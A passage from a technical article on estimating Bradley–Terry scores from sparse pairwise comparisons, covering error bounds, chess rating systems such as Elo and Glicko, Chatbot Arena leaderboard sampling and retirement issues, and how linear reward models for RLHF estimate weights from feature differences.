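|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2/n | n²/N | n² |
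| Star | 2 | n²/N | n log n |
| Path | n − 1 | n³/N to n⁴/N | n² log n |
| Barbell | about 1 | n³/N to n⁴/N | n⁵ log n |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose for very sparse or irregular graphs. To get around this, they suggest fitting each group separately, estimating the bridge from its own comparisons, and shifting one group's scores to match. About n² comparisons are then enough, with one for each pair inside a group and n on the bridge. But with a single bridge, the log-likelihood splits into separate parts, as it does for the ten responses, so an ordinary joint fit gives exactly the same scores. Most of the difference between n⁵ and n² therefore comes from the method of proof rather than from a lack of information in the data.

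### A bound for each pair

Earlier theory mostly covered graphs in which all pairs are about equally likely to meet. Fang and colleagues trace how theorists extended it step by step to uneven graphs, often at the price of conditions that are hard to check. The result of Han and colleagues from October 2026 avoids such conditions. If the range of true scores is bounded and algebraic connectivity grows faster than (log n)², then with high probability every pair satisfies, up to a constant factor,

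error in the estimated difference ≤ √(R*_ij · log n) + (log n)² / λ₂*.

The asterisks mean that each comparison is weighted by p(1 − p). The first term is the pair's own standard error, enlarged by a logarithm so that the bound holds for all pairs at once. The second term is the same for every pair and depends on the weakest part of the graph. It arises because the log-likelihood is not exactly quadratic, so errors in other items' scores systematically affect the estimate for i and j.

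The bound is not useful for small or weakly linked graphs. For the ten responses, the second term alone is about 14, before multiplying by any constant. The bound is useful for large graphs, where it separates the error determined by a pair's own links from the error that the rest of the graph can add.

One of the paper's examples, which GPT-6 helped to find, shows that the second term is sometimes necessary. Two items have true scores of 0.69 and −0.69. Each meets each of the other n − 2 items k times, and those items have true scores of 0 and never meet each other. The estimated lead of the first item over the second equals the true lead of 1.39, plus random noise with standard deviation 3/√((n − 2)k), plus a bias of 3/(4k). Adding opponents reduces the noise but not the bias, because each new opponent's score is also poorly measured. With 2,048 items and 20 comparisons per pair, the noise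 is about 0.015 and the bias about 0.038. In simulations with the same number of items, the bias dominated until each pair had about 200 comparisons.

In the simulations, the error for the worst pair can also be much larger than for a typical pair. In random graphs with between 2,048 and 16,384 items, where each item had between about 34 and 96 comparisons, the largest error over all pairs fell from 4.08 to 2.31 as the graphs grew. The true scores covered a range of 3. In a graph of 8,192 items, the average error for pairs among 20 ordinary items was 0.34. Across sampled pairs, the error rose in line with the square root of the effective resistance, as the first term predicts.

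### Uneven designs and confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval for a score difference usually runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. This relies on the normal approximation, in which the error follows a bell curve centred on zero, though the approximation still works if the bias is small compared with the standard error. Han and colleagues prove that it holds for a pair if (λ₂*)² · R*_ij is much larger than (log n)⁴. The condition can fail for items with very many comparisons, because their effective resistance, and therefore the standard error, is so low that the bias is no longer small by comparison.

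In the example with two items and 2,046 opponents, the bias of 0.038 is 2.5 times the standard error. By the paper's formula, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true lead only about 28% of the time. The estimate is accurate to within a few hundredths, but the interval is much too narrow.

A further simulation shows the same effect in a less artificial graph. Among 8,192 items, Han and colleagues picked 20 and raised the chance that each was compared with any other item from 0.8% to 80%, or from about 68 comparisons per item to about 6,550. The average error for pairs among the 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but the share of intervals that contained the true difference dropped well below 95% for those pairs while staying close to 95% for the rest. The general reason, according to Fang and colleagues, is that rarely compared items can limit the accuracy of estimates for the heavily compared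 items they are compared with. Correcting for the bias would solve the problem, but Han and colleagues leave an exact correction to future work.

Real comparison graphs can be uneven without reaching this point. Han and colleagues took the graph of men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024, with 1,076 players and 124,005 matches, and simulated new results from the fitted scores. Players had between 21 and 1,503 matches each. Standard errors for the difference between two players ranged from 0.10 to 0.64, and 90% lay between 0.15 and 0.45. For nine selected pairs, four of which had never met, the intervals contained the true difference between 93.6% and 96.4% of the time. The systematic part of the error was at most about a tenth of the standard error, far less than the second term of the bound allows. Because the simulated results came from the Bradley–Terry model itself, the simulation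 tests the precision of the estimates but not whether the model describes tennis.

### Indirect comparisons without the Bradley–Terry model

All these bounds assume that the Bradley–Terry model, or a close relative, is correct. If it is, a connected graph is enough, because with unlimited comparisons on every link the estimates converge to the true scores, even if some pairs are never compared. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, show that a connected graph is no longer enough under a weaker assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. This assumption requires only that the items have an order, and that an item's chance of winning does not fall when its opponent is replaced by one lower in the order.

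Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the two 3-to-1 odds and predicts that A beats C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity alone, A could beat C anywhere from 75% to 100% of the time. More comparisons of A with B and of B with C do not narrow that range.

In the ten-response example, the error can be large. Suppose the better of two responses always wins 75% of the time, however much better it is. Let A1 be the best response and B1 the second best, and let each group's remaining responses rank in numerical order. Then A2 to A5 could all be better than B2 to B5, or all worse. Both orders give the same win probabilities for every pair that annotators compare, so no amount of data on those pairs can distinguish them. The Bradley–Terry fit still predicts that A2 leads B2 by log 3 and wins 75%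 of the time, because A1 leads B1 by log 3 and the win probabilities within the two groups are the same. If A2 to A5 are actually worse than B2 to B5, A2 beats B2 only 25% of the time. More data on the same pairs would shrink the reported standard error towards zero without correcting the estimate.

Pananjady and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound for large graphs. On a barbell, the worst-case average squared error in the win probabilities stays at or above about 1/16, an error of around 25 percentage points. On a star, the bound is close to 1/4, or 50 points, because the outer items are never compared with each other and could be in any order consistent with their results against the centre. The star is therefore among the worst designs if the items have only an order, even though it is among the best if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

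Their result concerns the worst case, in which the items are placed in the graph as unfavourably as possible. If the items are placed at random, the error is at most of the order of the average of 1/√d_i over the items. Even two completely separate groups then allow good estimates if the groups are large, because each item is compared with a random sample of opponents and its share of wins roughly indicates its overall rank. The error remains large for the star and the path, whose items have too few opponents. Random placement also poorly describes data in which similar items are mostly compared with each other. Pananjady and colleagues give the example of films, which people compare more often within a genre than across genres.

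An indirect comparison therefore has two sources of error. The first is random error, which builds up along the routes between the two items. Effective resistance measures this error, and confidence intervals can reflect it. The second is error from assuming that log-odds add up along a route, which no standard error includes. Longer routes increase the random error and rely more heavily on the assumption.

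The data can test the assumption only where the graph contains a loop. On a tree, such as a star or a path, n − 1 links determine n − 1 score differences. The Bradley–Terry model therefore reproduces any set of mixed results exactly, and a perfect fit is no evidence for it. The bridge between A1 and B1 is not part of a loop either, so the model could fit all 400 comparisons within the groups and still make wrong predictions across them. If annotators also compared A2 with B2, the two bridges would close a loop, and the direct result could contradict the indirect one. Detecting a contradiction would take a fair number of comparisons. With about 30, an observed win rate near 75% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, roughly half the distance between 75% and 90%.

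## How chess ratings and chatbot leaderboards treat players with few games

Chess organisations have to rank players with thousands of games alongside players with three. Most use a rating system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo developed in the early 1960s, or a system derived from it.

### Elo ratings

An Elo rating is a Bradley–Terry score on a different scale. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and a player who leads the opponent by D rating points has the expected score

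E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and one unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points. After a game with result S and expected score E, the player's rating changes by K · (S − E), where the federation chooses the constant K. With K = 32, if two players rated 1700 play each other, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16.

S − E is also the slope of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood for that game, so each update is a gradient step with a fixed learning rate. Elo ratings stay finite because each game moves them by only one step. Ten straight wins over an opponent whose rating stays at 1500 raise a 1500 player to about 1631, whereas the maximum likelihood estimate would be infinite.

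The fixed step also keeps a rating from settling. Against equal opponents with accurate ratings and K = 32, each new game reduces the influence of earlier results by about 5%, so a result loses half its influence in 15 games. Some discounting of old results is useful because players improve and decline. But even if a player's strength is constant, the rating is still typically off by about 53 points after 2,000 games.

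A rating of 1700 does not show how many games it is based on. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this the fundamental weakness of Elo's system, which treats all ratings as equally precise. Kaloumenos (2012), a member of the world chess federation's rating commission, adds in *Elo vs Glicko* that Elo treats a rating as reliable however long the player has been inactive. Some organisations worked around the problem by labelling players. The Free Internet Chess Server (FICS) used to call players with fewer than 20 games "provisional" and everyone else "established", and rate each group with a separate formula.

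### Glicko's rating deviation

In 1995, the statistician Mark Glickman replaced the two labels with a number. His Glicko system stores a rating and a rating deviation (RD) for every player. The RD is the standard deviation of the player's plausible true ratings, so the true rating has about a 95% chance of being within two RDs of the published one. A new player usually starts at 1500 with an RD of 350, which is about 2 in log-odds. An RD of 50 is about 0.29 in log-odds.

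A player's rating deviation (RD) shrinks with games and grows with inactivity. After a time t without games it becomes √(RD² + ct), where c is a constant, up to a maximum of 350, the RD of a new player. ICCF (2018), a working-group report of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, notes that Glickman's example calculation assumes five idle years before a typical player is as uncertain as a newcomer. If a typical RD is 50, it grows to about 163 after one idle year and 225 after two. Inactivity does not change the rating itself.

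Glicko also discounts results against opponents whose own ratings are uncertain. The discount for an opponent j is

g_j = 1 / √(1 + 3q²·RD_j²/π²), with q = ln(10)/400.

It is close to 1 for a well-established opponent and 0.67 for a newcomer. Glicko multiplies the rating difference by g_j before computing the expected score E_j, which moves the expected score towards one half. The updates after a set of games are then

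1/d² = q² · Σ g_j² · E_j(1 − E_j)

new RD = 1 / √(1/RD² + 1/d²)

new rating = old rating + q · (new RD)² · Σ g_j (S_j − E_j).

Here 1/RD² is the precision of the rating before the games, and 1/d² is the precision that the games add. The factor E_j(1 − E_j) is the same p(1 − p) that makes uneven matches less informative in a Bradley–Terry fit.

*Glicko Rating System* (Needham, 2013) reproduces Glickman's example step by step in code. In the example, a player with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 200 wins one game and loses two.

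| Opponent's rating and RD | Result | Discount g | Expected score | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400, RD 30 | Win | 1.00 | 0.64 | +47 |
| 1550, RD 100 | Loss | 0.95 | 0.43 | −54 |
| 1700, RD 300 | Loss | 0.72 | 0.30 | −29 |

The new rating is 1464 and the new RD is 151. The third game adds about 40% less precision than it would against a 1700 opponent with an RD of 30. If the player had started with an RD of 50, the same three results would have lowered the rating only to 1496. Elo with K = 32 would give 1490 for either starting RD.

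In Glicko, unlike in Elo, one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. Suppose one of two 1700 players returns after many years with a rating deviation (RD) of 350, while the other plays every weekend and has an RD of 50. If the returning player wins, that player gains about 175 points and the regular player loses about 5. Glickman explains in FICS's *Vek-splanation of the Glicko Ratings System* that beating a precisely rated player is informative, while losing to someone of uncertain strength provides little information. The rating service Ratings Central applies the same principle. In its *Examples of Point Changes*, a player at 1500 with a standard deviation of 200 gains 577 points for beating a 2500 player whose standard deviation is 30, but 435 if the opponent's is 200.

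Glickman's later system, Glicko-2, gives each player a volatility that rises when results are inconsistent with the rating. A run of surprising results then increases the rating's uncertainty, whereas in the original Glicko every game reduces it. This matters for players whose strength can change suddenly. The quality of a fixed response to a fixed prompt does not change, although the judges' standards can.

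An interval around a rating can also describe how much a player's form varies, rather than how uncertain the rating is. US Chess (2024) proposed a 90% interval calculated from the mean and spread of a player's performances in each recent tournament. The player in its example has 35 games in eight tournaments. More tournaments would make the estimate of the mean more precise but would not narrow the interval, because it reflects the spread of the performances themselves.

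Draws can also make a rating less reliable than the number of games suggests. Correspondence players now rely heavily on chess engines, and nearly all games between the highest-rated players end in draws. Elo treats a draw as evidence of equal strength, so with K = 32, a player rated 200 points above an opponent loses about 8 points for each draw. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the correspondence chess federation has replaced its 1980s rating system with one by Glickman that models the probability of a draw. Chatbot leaderboards have a similar problem with ties, because users can also declare two answers equally good.

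### Ranking by a cautious score

Storing the uncertainty does not by itself keep a lucky newcomer off the top of a table. TrueSkill, which Microsoft Research developed for matchmaking on the Xbox network, deals with this in the number it displays. It describes each player's skill by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the leaderboard shows

μ − 3σ.

A player's displayed skill is μ − 3σ, where μ is the mean of the system's estimate of their skill and σ is its standard deviation. If the normal distribution is right, the player's true skill exceeds this number with a probability of about 99.9%. New players start with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, so their displayed skill is 0. If two new players play a game that can't end in a draw, the winner's mean rises to about 29.2 and both standard deviations fall to about 7.2, so the winner displays 7.6 and the loser −0.8. A player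 with a mean of 30 and a σ of 6 displays 12, while a veteran with a mean of 25 and a σ of 1 displays 22.

The displayed number is a deliberately low estimate of skill, especially for newcomers, so that players are ranked by what their results have already established. It also gives players a reason to keep playing, since σ falls with further games. Matchmaking needs the full distribution. The same subtraction applied to rewards is called pessimism.

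The chess site Lichess instead uses a cutoff that allows only players with a low enough RD onto its leaderboards. According to *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, an article on the site, cheaters and "peaksitters", who stop playing after a winning streak, used to get onto them easily. Lichess lowered the permitted RD and let RDs grow with inactivity, so a player who stops now drops off the leaderboard. Unlike the TrueSkill display, which penalises every player in proportion to the remaining uncertainty, a cutoff treats everyone below it alike.

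### Isolated pools

Chess ratings and chatbot leaderboards rely on games that link all the players. If a group plays only among itself, its ratings can rank the members correctly but still be hundreds of points too high or too low compared with everyone else's.

The best-known case in chess is Claude Bloodgood, an American prisoner. He knew the rating system well. Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood* recounts that he was the Virginia Chess Federation's rating statistician in the early 1960s, when his own rating reached 2043. He later organised tournaments and matches in prison, where he played much weaker inmates. By 1996 his rating was 2702. The biography *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood* places him second in the United States, behind Gata Kamsky, though another account puts him around twelfth. The biography judges that his real strength was much lower than his rating.

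Easy wins alone do not explain such a rating. With the same K for both players, Elo only moves points from the loser to the winner, so a closed group cannot raise its own average, but new members can bring points in. According to the bookseller Blackwell's description of Bloodgood's chess book *The Tactical Grob* (2007), it is widely believed that he and other inmates deliberately lost to newcomers to give them high ratings. If a newcomer enters at 2200 in this way and then falls to 1500 by losing to the others, the others gain 700 points between them. Any rule that rates newcomers too generously has the same effect, even without deliberate losses.

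The US Chess Federation later changed several of its rating rules. Nobody could have estimated the size of the error from games between inmates alone, because without games against outsiders, the effective resistance between an inmate and an outsider is infinite. Ten games between inmates and outsiders of similar strength would have been enough to estimate the offset with a standard error of about 110 points.

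Glicko's rating deviation (RD) would not have exposed the problem either. It falls with every game, even within an isolated pool, because the formula treats the errors in different players' ratings as independent. Suppose ten newcomers, each starting at 1500 with an RD of 350, play only each other until their RDs are 50. Their games provide no information about the group's average strength, so the standard deviation of that average is still 350/√10, or about 111 points. This figure assumes that the ten are a random sample of newcomers. If they are all beginners or all masters, the error can be much larger. The RD understates the uncertainty in a closed pool because it assumes that the opponents' ratings have a reliable common level.

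Organisations also create separate pools on purpose. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2015) describes five systems, three for over-the-board games and two for online games, with formulas that apply to each separately. The same person can therefore have several ratings, and a difference of 100 points between two of them does not necessarily mean that the person plays one kind of chess better.

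### League schedules

Sports leagues group their teams too, but they schedule games between the groups. *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model* (Yan, Xu and Yang, 2011) analyses two such designs. The first is a simplified National Football League, with 32 teams in eight divisions of four. The divisions form a chain, and every team plays all the others in its own division and all the teams in the neighbouring divisions. With K equal groups, only 2/K of the possible pairs of teams from different groups play each other, which is a quarter for eight divisions.

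A chain of games connects all the teams, but errors accumulate along it. If every scheduled pair plays once and the teams are about equally strong, the estimated difference in average strength between two neighbouring divisions has a standard error of 0.5 in log-odds. Between the first and eighth divisions, the standard error is 1.3. The actual league schedules additional games, which shorten the chains between teams.

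Yan and colleagues prove that the largest relative error in the teams' estimated strengths tends to zero as the number of teams grows, if the number of groups stays fixed and the strengths do not spread out too quickly. The theorem is of little use for a real league because its error bound contains the factor exp(M⁴/τ⁶), where M is the ratio of the strongest team's strength to the weakest's and τ is roughly the share of teams in the smallest group. For the NFL, with τ = 1/16, the exponent is at least 16.8 million.

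The simulations are more informative. They divide about 100 items into a chain of groups, compare each scheduled pair once, and measure how often Ford's condition fails, in which case no finite estimate exists.

| Range of true scores (log-odds) | 5 groups | 10 groups | 21 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 12.7% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| 2.3 | 0% | 4.7% | 89.2% |
| 3.5 | 4.3% | 40.5% | 99.4% |

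Adding groups makes the chain longer but also reduces the number of games. An item in the middle of the chain has 59 opponents when there are five groups and about 13 when there are 21. The simulations therefore do not separate the effect of a longer chain from the effect of having less data.

The second design follows American college football, where 120 teams are mostly organised into 11 conferences. A team plays roughly eight to eleven games inside its conference and at most three outside it. A conference is still not an isolated pool, because its outside games are spread across many of its teams and can be against many other conferences. Suppose there are 11 conferences of 11 teams, every team plays everyone in its conference once, and each has three outside games spread evenly over the other conferences. Only about three games directly link any pair of conferences, but the other nine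 conferences also link them indirectly, so the estimated difference between their average strengths has a standard error of about 0.5. The estimated difference between two teams in the same conference has a standard error of about 0.76.

Among the ten responses in the previous section, all the information about the gap between the groups came from a single pair, A1 and B1. A league instead has a modest share of its games between teams from different groups and spreads those games over many teams, so no single unusual matchup determines how the groups compare.

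### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, applies these methods to language models. A user submits a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The leaderboard first used Elo and then switched to a Bradley–Terry fit of all the votes. This makes sense for a fixed model because old votes stay relevant, whereas a chess player's old games become less relevant as the player changes. The joint fit also does not depend on the order in which the votes arrived.

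The published score is a rescaled Bradley–Terry score with a 95% interval. The bootstrap can produce this interval by repeatedly drawing a new set of votes from the existing ones at random, with repetition, and refitting the scores each time. The middle 95% of the refitted scores form the interval. The organisers' 2024 paper also describes a formula for the standard error that remains valid when the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly. Both methods need many votes per model. With one vote, every bootstrap sample contains the same win, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty.

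Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, submitted the same version of Aya-Vision-8B to the arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with an interval of about ±20 points, and four other models ranked between them. On a chess-like scale, an interval that wide corresponds to roughly 1,000 votes, and a 17-point difference to a 52.4% win rate. The difference is about one standard error, so the intervals described the uncertainty correctly, but the leaderboard order still made one copy look better than the other. A provider who can test many versions and publish only the best score benefits from this noise.

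### Who gets the votes

The arena's organisers proposed a sampling rule that sends votes where they reduce uncertainty most. For a pair with n votes and an estimated variance of v per vote, the chance of selecting it is proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

which is the reduction in its standard error from one more vote. Between two equally noisy pairs, the rule selects one with 100 votes about a thousand times as often as one with 10,000.

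Singh and colleagues found that sampling was uneven in practice when they examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They measured a model's sampling rate as the percentage of a day's votes that included it. Between January and March 2025, the highest rate for any model from Google or OpenAI was 34%, compared with 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. These are single-day peaks, so they do not show each model's total votes. If the gap between 34% and 3.3% lasted, the Reka model would collect about a tenth as many votes in the same time, and its standard error would be 3.2 times as large.

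If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the schedule does not depend on the results, a rarely sampled model's score is noisier but not biased. Bias can enter when results influence the schedule. Fang and colleagues point out that statistical analyses often assume that the choice of comparisons is independent of the items' strengths, and a leaderboard that samples strong models more often breaks this assumption. A model dropped after unlucky early votes is also left with a score that is too low, while a model that stays receives more votes, which can correct an early error.

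Providers can also train on the prompts that users send to their models, and this use of arena data matters more for the ranking. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, increasing the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. A provider with more arena data can therefore raise its score without improving comparably elsewhere.

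LMArena rejected the charge of unfair treatment, replying that all providers were welcome to submit models and that one provider's choice to submit more did not make the process unfair to another. This reply covers who may take part but does not explain why the sampling rates differed so widely from the organisers' own rule. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and therefore a stake in the dispute.

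### Retired models

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had dropped to a sampling rate near zero without notice to their providers. The official list of retired models contained only 47. Open-weight and fully open-source models made up 64% of the silently retired models. The published policy allows retirement after 3,000 votes if the same series has two newer models, or if more than three providers offer better models at the same price or less.

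Three thousand votes are enough to estimate a model's score well at the time they are cast, with a standard error of about 6 points if its opponents are equally strong and have well-known scores. Those votes remain in the fit after the model is retired. But later models are never compared directly with the retired one, so ranking them against it depends on models that stayed long enough to be compared with both.

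If no such model exists, the comparison graph splits, and the gap between the generations is undetermined, as it was for Bloodgood's prison. If only one model connects the generations, the random error can still be small. With 1,000 votes on each side, the standard error of the indirect comparison is about 16 points. But the comparison assumes that the win probabilities stayed the same while users' prompts changed.

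Suppose users first send easy prompts, on which a long-lived model beats an old one 55% of the time. After the old model retires, users switch to harder prompts, on which a new model beats the long-lived one 75% of the time. Adding the two leads puts the new model 226 points ahead of the old one. If the long-lived model would have beaten the old one 80% of the time on the harder prompts, the new model's lead on those prompts would be 432 points. The leaderboard would overrate the retired model by about 206 points, and more votes of the same kinds would not correct this. Continuing to collect occasional votes on a few old models would reveal the change.

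Singh and colleagues ask the organisers to publish a full list of removed models and to retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models. They also recommend returning to the organisers' own sampling rule. Retiring equal shares would be fairer to providers, but it would not guarantee a well-connected graph, because that depends on which models stay and which models they are compared with.

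### A handful of votes

First place can depend on very few votes, even in a large, connected dataset. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched arena data for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the leader. In one dataset of about 57,000 votes, removing two changed the leader.

Deleting a few votes can change the order of two models whose scores are close. For a model with n votes against equal opponents, deleting one loss raises its score by about 2/n in log-odds. With 3,000 votes, that is 0.12 points on the arena's scale, so deleting nine losses closes a one-point gap. The standard error at this sample size is about 6 points, so the votes do not establish which of two models one point apart is better.

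Huang and colleagues chose which two votes to remove for their effect on the ranking, so the result does not mean that removing two random votes would change the leader. Both models' scores barely move, so the result also does not show that the scores are unreliable. A reader who sees only the ranking cannot distinguish a lead of one point from a lead of a hundred. Listing models with overlapping intervals as tied would remove most of the ranking's sensitivity to a few votes.

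The September 2026 survey by Fang and colleagues describes the plain Bradley–Terry model as a baseline for ranking language models, with newer extensions that account for the context of each comparison or allow more detailed outcomes than a win or a loss. Such extensions can represent a language model that is strong at programming and weak at creative writing. But they also divide the votes among more quantities, so a language model with enough votes for one overall score may have too few for a score in each category.

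### One comparison per response

All these systems rely on comparing the same player repeatedly, but most responses in a reward dataset are compared only once. A chess player's rating deviation (RD) falls when the player returns for another game, a league can schedule a team against another division the next week, and the arena can collect more votes on a model with a wide confidence interval.

If Glicko were used to rate the responses in a preference dataset, each response might start at 1500 with a rating deviation (RD) of 350 and be compared once with another new response. Each winner would then end at about 1662 and each loser at about 1338, all with an RD of about 290. The system would represent the uncertainty reasonably well, but it would give every winner the same rating, whether the response was brilliant or only less bad than the one it beat.

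Such ratings are tolerable on a leaderboard for a few days while votes accumulate, but a reward model has to distinguish between the winners immediately and score new responses that have never been compared. It has to get the additional information from the text of the responses, using similarities it has learned from other comparisons.

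## How a reward model scores responses that were hardly ever compared

If a reward model treated every response as a separate item, its comparison graph would split into small disconnected groups, one per prompt. With one comparison per prompt, every score difference would be infinite or undetermined, and a new response would have no score.

A reward model avoids this by scoring features that responses share, so a comparison between two poems of different lengths also shifts the rewards of long and short medical answers. Sun and colleagues compare this to the way sports analysts rate a new team from its line-up or funding before it has played. A response that nobody compared can therefore have a well-determined reward, as long as it differs from other responses only along directions in feature space that many comparisons vary, such as the number of citations or the bluntness of the tone.

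### The linear reward model

The pretrained network turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of numbers φ(x, y), the features. The final layer takes a weighted sum of them,

r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y).

According to Liu and colleagues, the list of features has 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Developers usually train the whole network, but the theory is simplest when the features stay fixed and only the weights θ change.

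Write z for the feature difference between the two responses in a comparison. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the first response a win probability of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵀz)),

which is a logistic regression on feature differences. The log-likelihood of one comparison has slope (1 − p)z if the first response won and −pz if it lost. In both cases, its second derivative is −p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Adding these up over all comparisons and reversing the sign gives the Fisher information, in the form that Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use for reward models:

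I = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ.

With enough comparisons, the errors in the estimated weights have a covariance matrix of about I⁻¹. The margin between two responses whose features differ by v is θᵀv, so

variance of the margin ≈ vᵀ I⁻¹ v.

A comparison adds information only along its own z. If the two responses differ by twice as much and p stays the same, the comparison adds four times as much information.

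The comparison graph is the special case in which every response has its own feature, so z contains a 1 for one response, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. The Fisher information is then the weighted graph Laplacian, and the variance of the margin between two responses is the effective resistance between them.

### Length and citations

Suppose a developer has 1,010 prompts with one comparison each, and only two features matter, length and citation use. In 1,000 of the comparisons, the responses differ by one unit of length and use citations equally. In the other 10, they differ by one unit of citation use and have the same length. If p is close to one half, each comparison adds about 1/4 to the Fisher information for the feature that differs, giving totals of about 250 for length and 2.5 for citations. The standard error of each weight is one divided by the square root of its information.

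| Difference between two responses | Standard error of the margin | Win probabilities within two standard errors, if equally good |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of length | 0.06 | 47% to 53% |
| Three units of length | 0.19 | 41% to 59% |
| One unit of citation use | 0.63 | 22% to 78% |
| Three units of citation use | 1.90 | 2% to 98% |

Each of the 2,020 responses appears in exactly one comparison, so counting comparisons per response would not reveal these differences. Another 1,000 comparisons on length would leave the standard error for citations at 0.63. Reducing it to 0.06 would take 990 more comparisons that vary citations.

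If one unit of citation use is really worth 0.5, the estimated weight has the wrong sign about 21% of the time. When it does, the reward model misranks every pair that differs only in citations. A larger difference in citation use makes the mistake bigger but no less likely, because the true margin and its error grow in the same proportion.

These figures also assume that the ten comparisons don't all go the same way. If one unit of citation use is worth 2, there is a 28% chance that they do, and the fitted weight is then infinite. This is Ford's condition in another form. No finite estimate exists when some choice of weights never scores a loser above its winner and scores at least one winner strictly higher than its loser. With fewer comparisons than features, such a choice nearly always exists, because the weights can fit any set of results as long as no feature difference is a linear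 combination of the others. The expert-written dataset described earlier has fewer comparisons (5,386) than LLaMA 70B has features (8,192).

A good average fit can hide a badly estimated weight. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√[(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)] ≤ C · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n],

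where θ̂ is the estimate, Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the n comparisons, d is the number of features and C is a constant. The left-hand side is the typical error in the margins of the training pairs. In the example, an error of 1 in the citation weight adds no more to it than an error of 0.1 in the length weight, because only 10 of the 1,010 pairs differ in citations. The theorem therefore says little about a response with many citations.

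Features of real responses are also correlated. If every response with more citations is also more formal, the comparisons determine only the combined effect of citations and formality. The reward for an informal response with many citations then depends on how the fitted model happens to split that effect between the two features.

Researchers have started to describe which features vary in real datasets. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits a linear preference model to 50 features described in words. The largest weight for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, is 0.28 for including educational content. For SHP, a dataset built from Reddit posts, being longer and more detailed has a weight of 0.17. These weights don't show how many comparisons were between responses that differed in the feature. *What's In My Human Feedback?* describes the preferences a dataset can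 measure separately from those its annotators express. Across seven datasets, a small number of readable features account for most of the signal.

### Directions that no comparison varies

If no comparison varies a feature, its row and column in the Fisher information are zero, and every value of its weight fits the data equally well, but the reward model still returns a score. In the linear model, gradient descent moves θ only along the feature differences in the data, so the feature's weight keeps its starting value unless the developers also use a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The reward then depends partly on the random starting values and on the features that the network learned in pretraining.

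*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measures how much rewards can differ between fits to the same data. Its experiment trains a reward model based on Gemma-2B-IT, freezes the network, and then trains ten separate final layers on the same comparisons. The variance of the rewards across the ten layers ranges from 3 to 14 and averages more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. The paper attributes the disagreement to limited data and randomness in the optimisation. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because two layers can give different rewards to both responses in a pair and still agree on the difference between them.

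Pretraining affects these scores more systematically. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring tokens included five words about relationships and none about achievement or freedom. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

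The same difference appears between reward models trained in the same way on the same preference data, and in the word probabilities of their base models. Christian and colleagues varied the source and number of comparisons and called the difference "surprisingly durable". One-word answers to such questions are presumably rare in preference data, so few comparisons bear directly on whether "love" should score above "freedom".

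*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a smaller effect of the same kind on full responses. Reward models rank the outputs of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even when the models are separated by training data.

More comparisons cannot help a reward model tell two responses apart if the network gives them the same features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first, the embedding loss, comes from distinctions that the features miss. The second comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce, such as a rock–paper–scissors cycle. Features that keep every distinction remove the embedding loss, but the second part can remain.

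### Offsets between prompts

Both responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt, so any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of z. Ordinary preference datasets therefore cannot determine each prompt's offset.

Much of RLHF is unaffected by this. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the best response to that prompt nor the policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty. Christian and colleagues write the same freedom into their formula for treating the difference between two language models as a reward:

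r(x, y) = c(x) + β · log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)].

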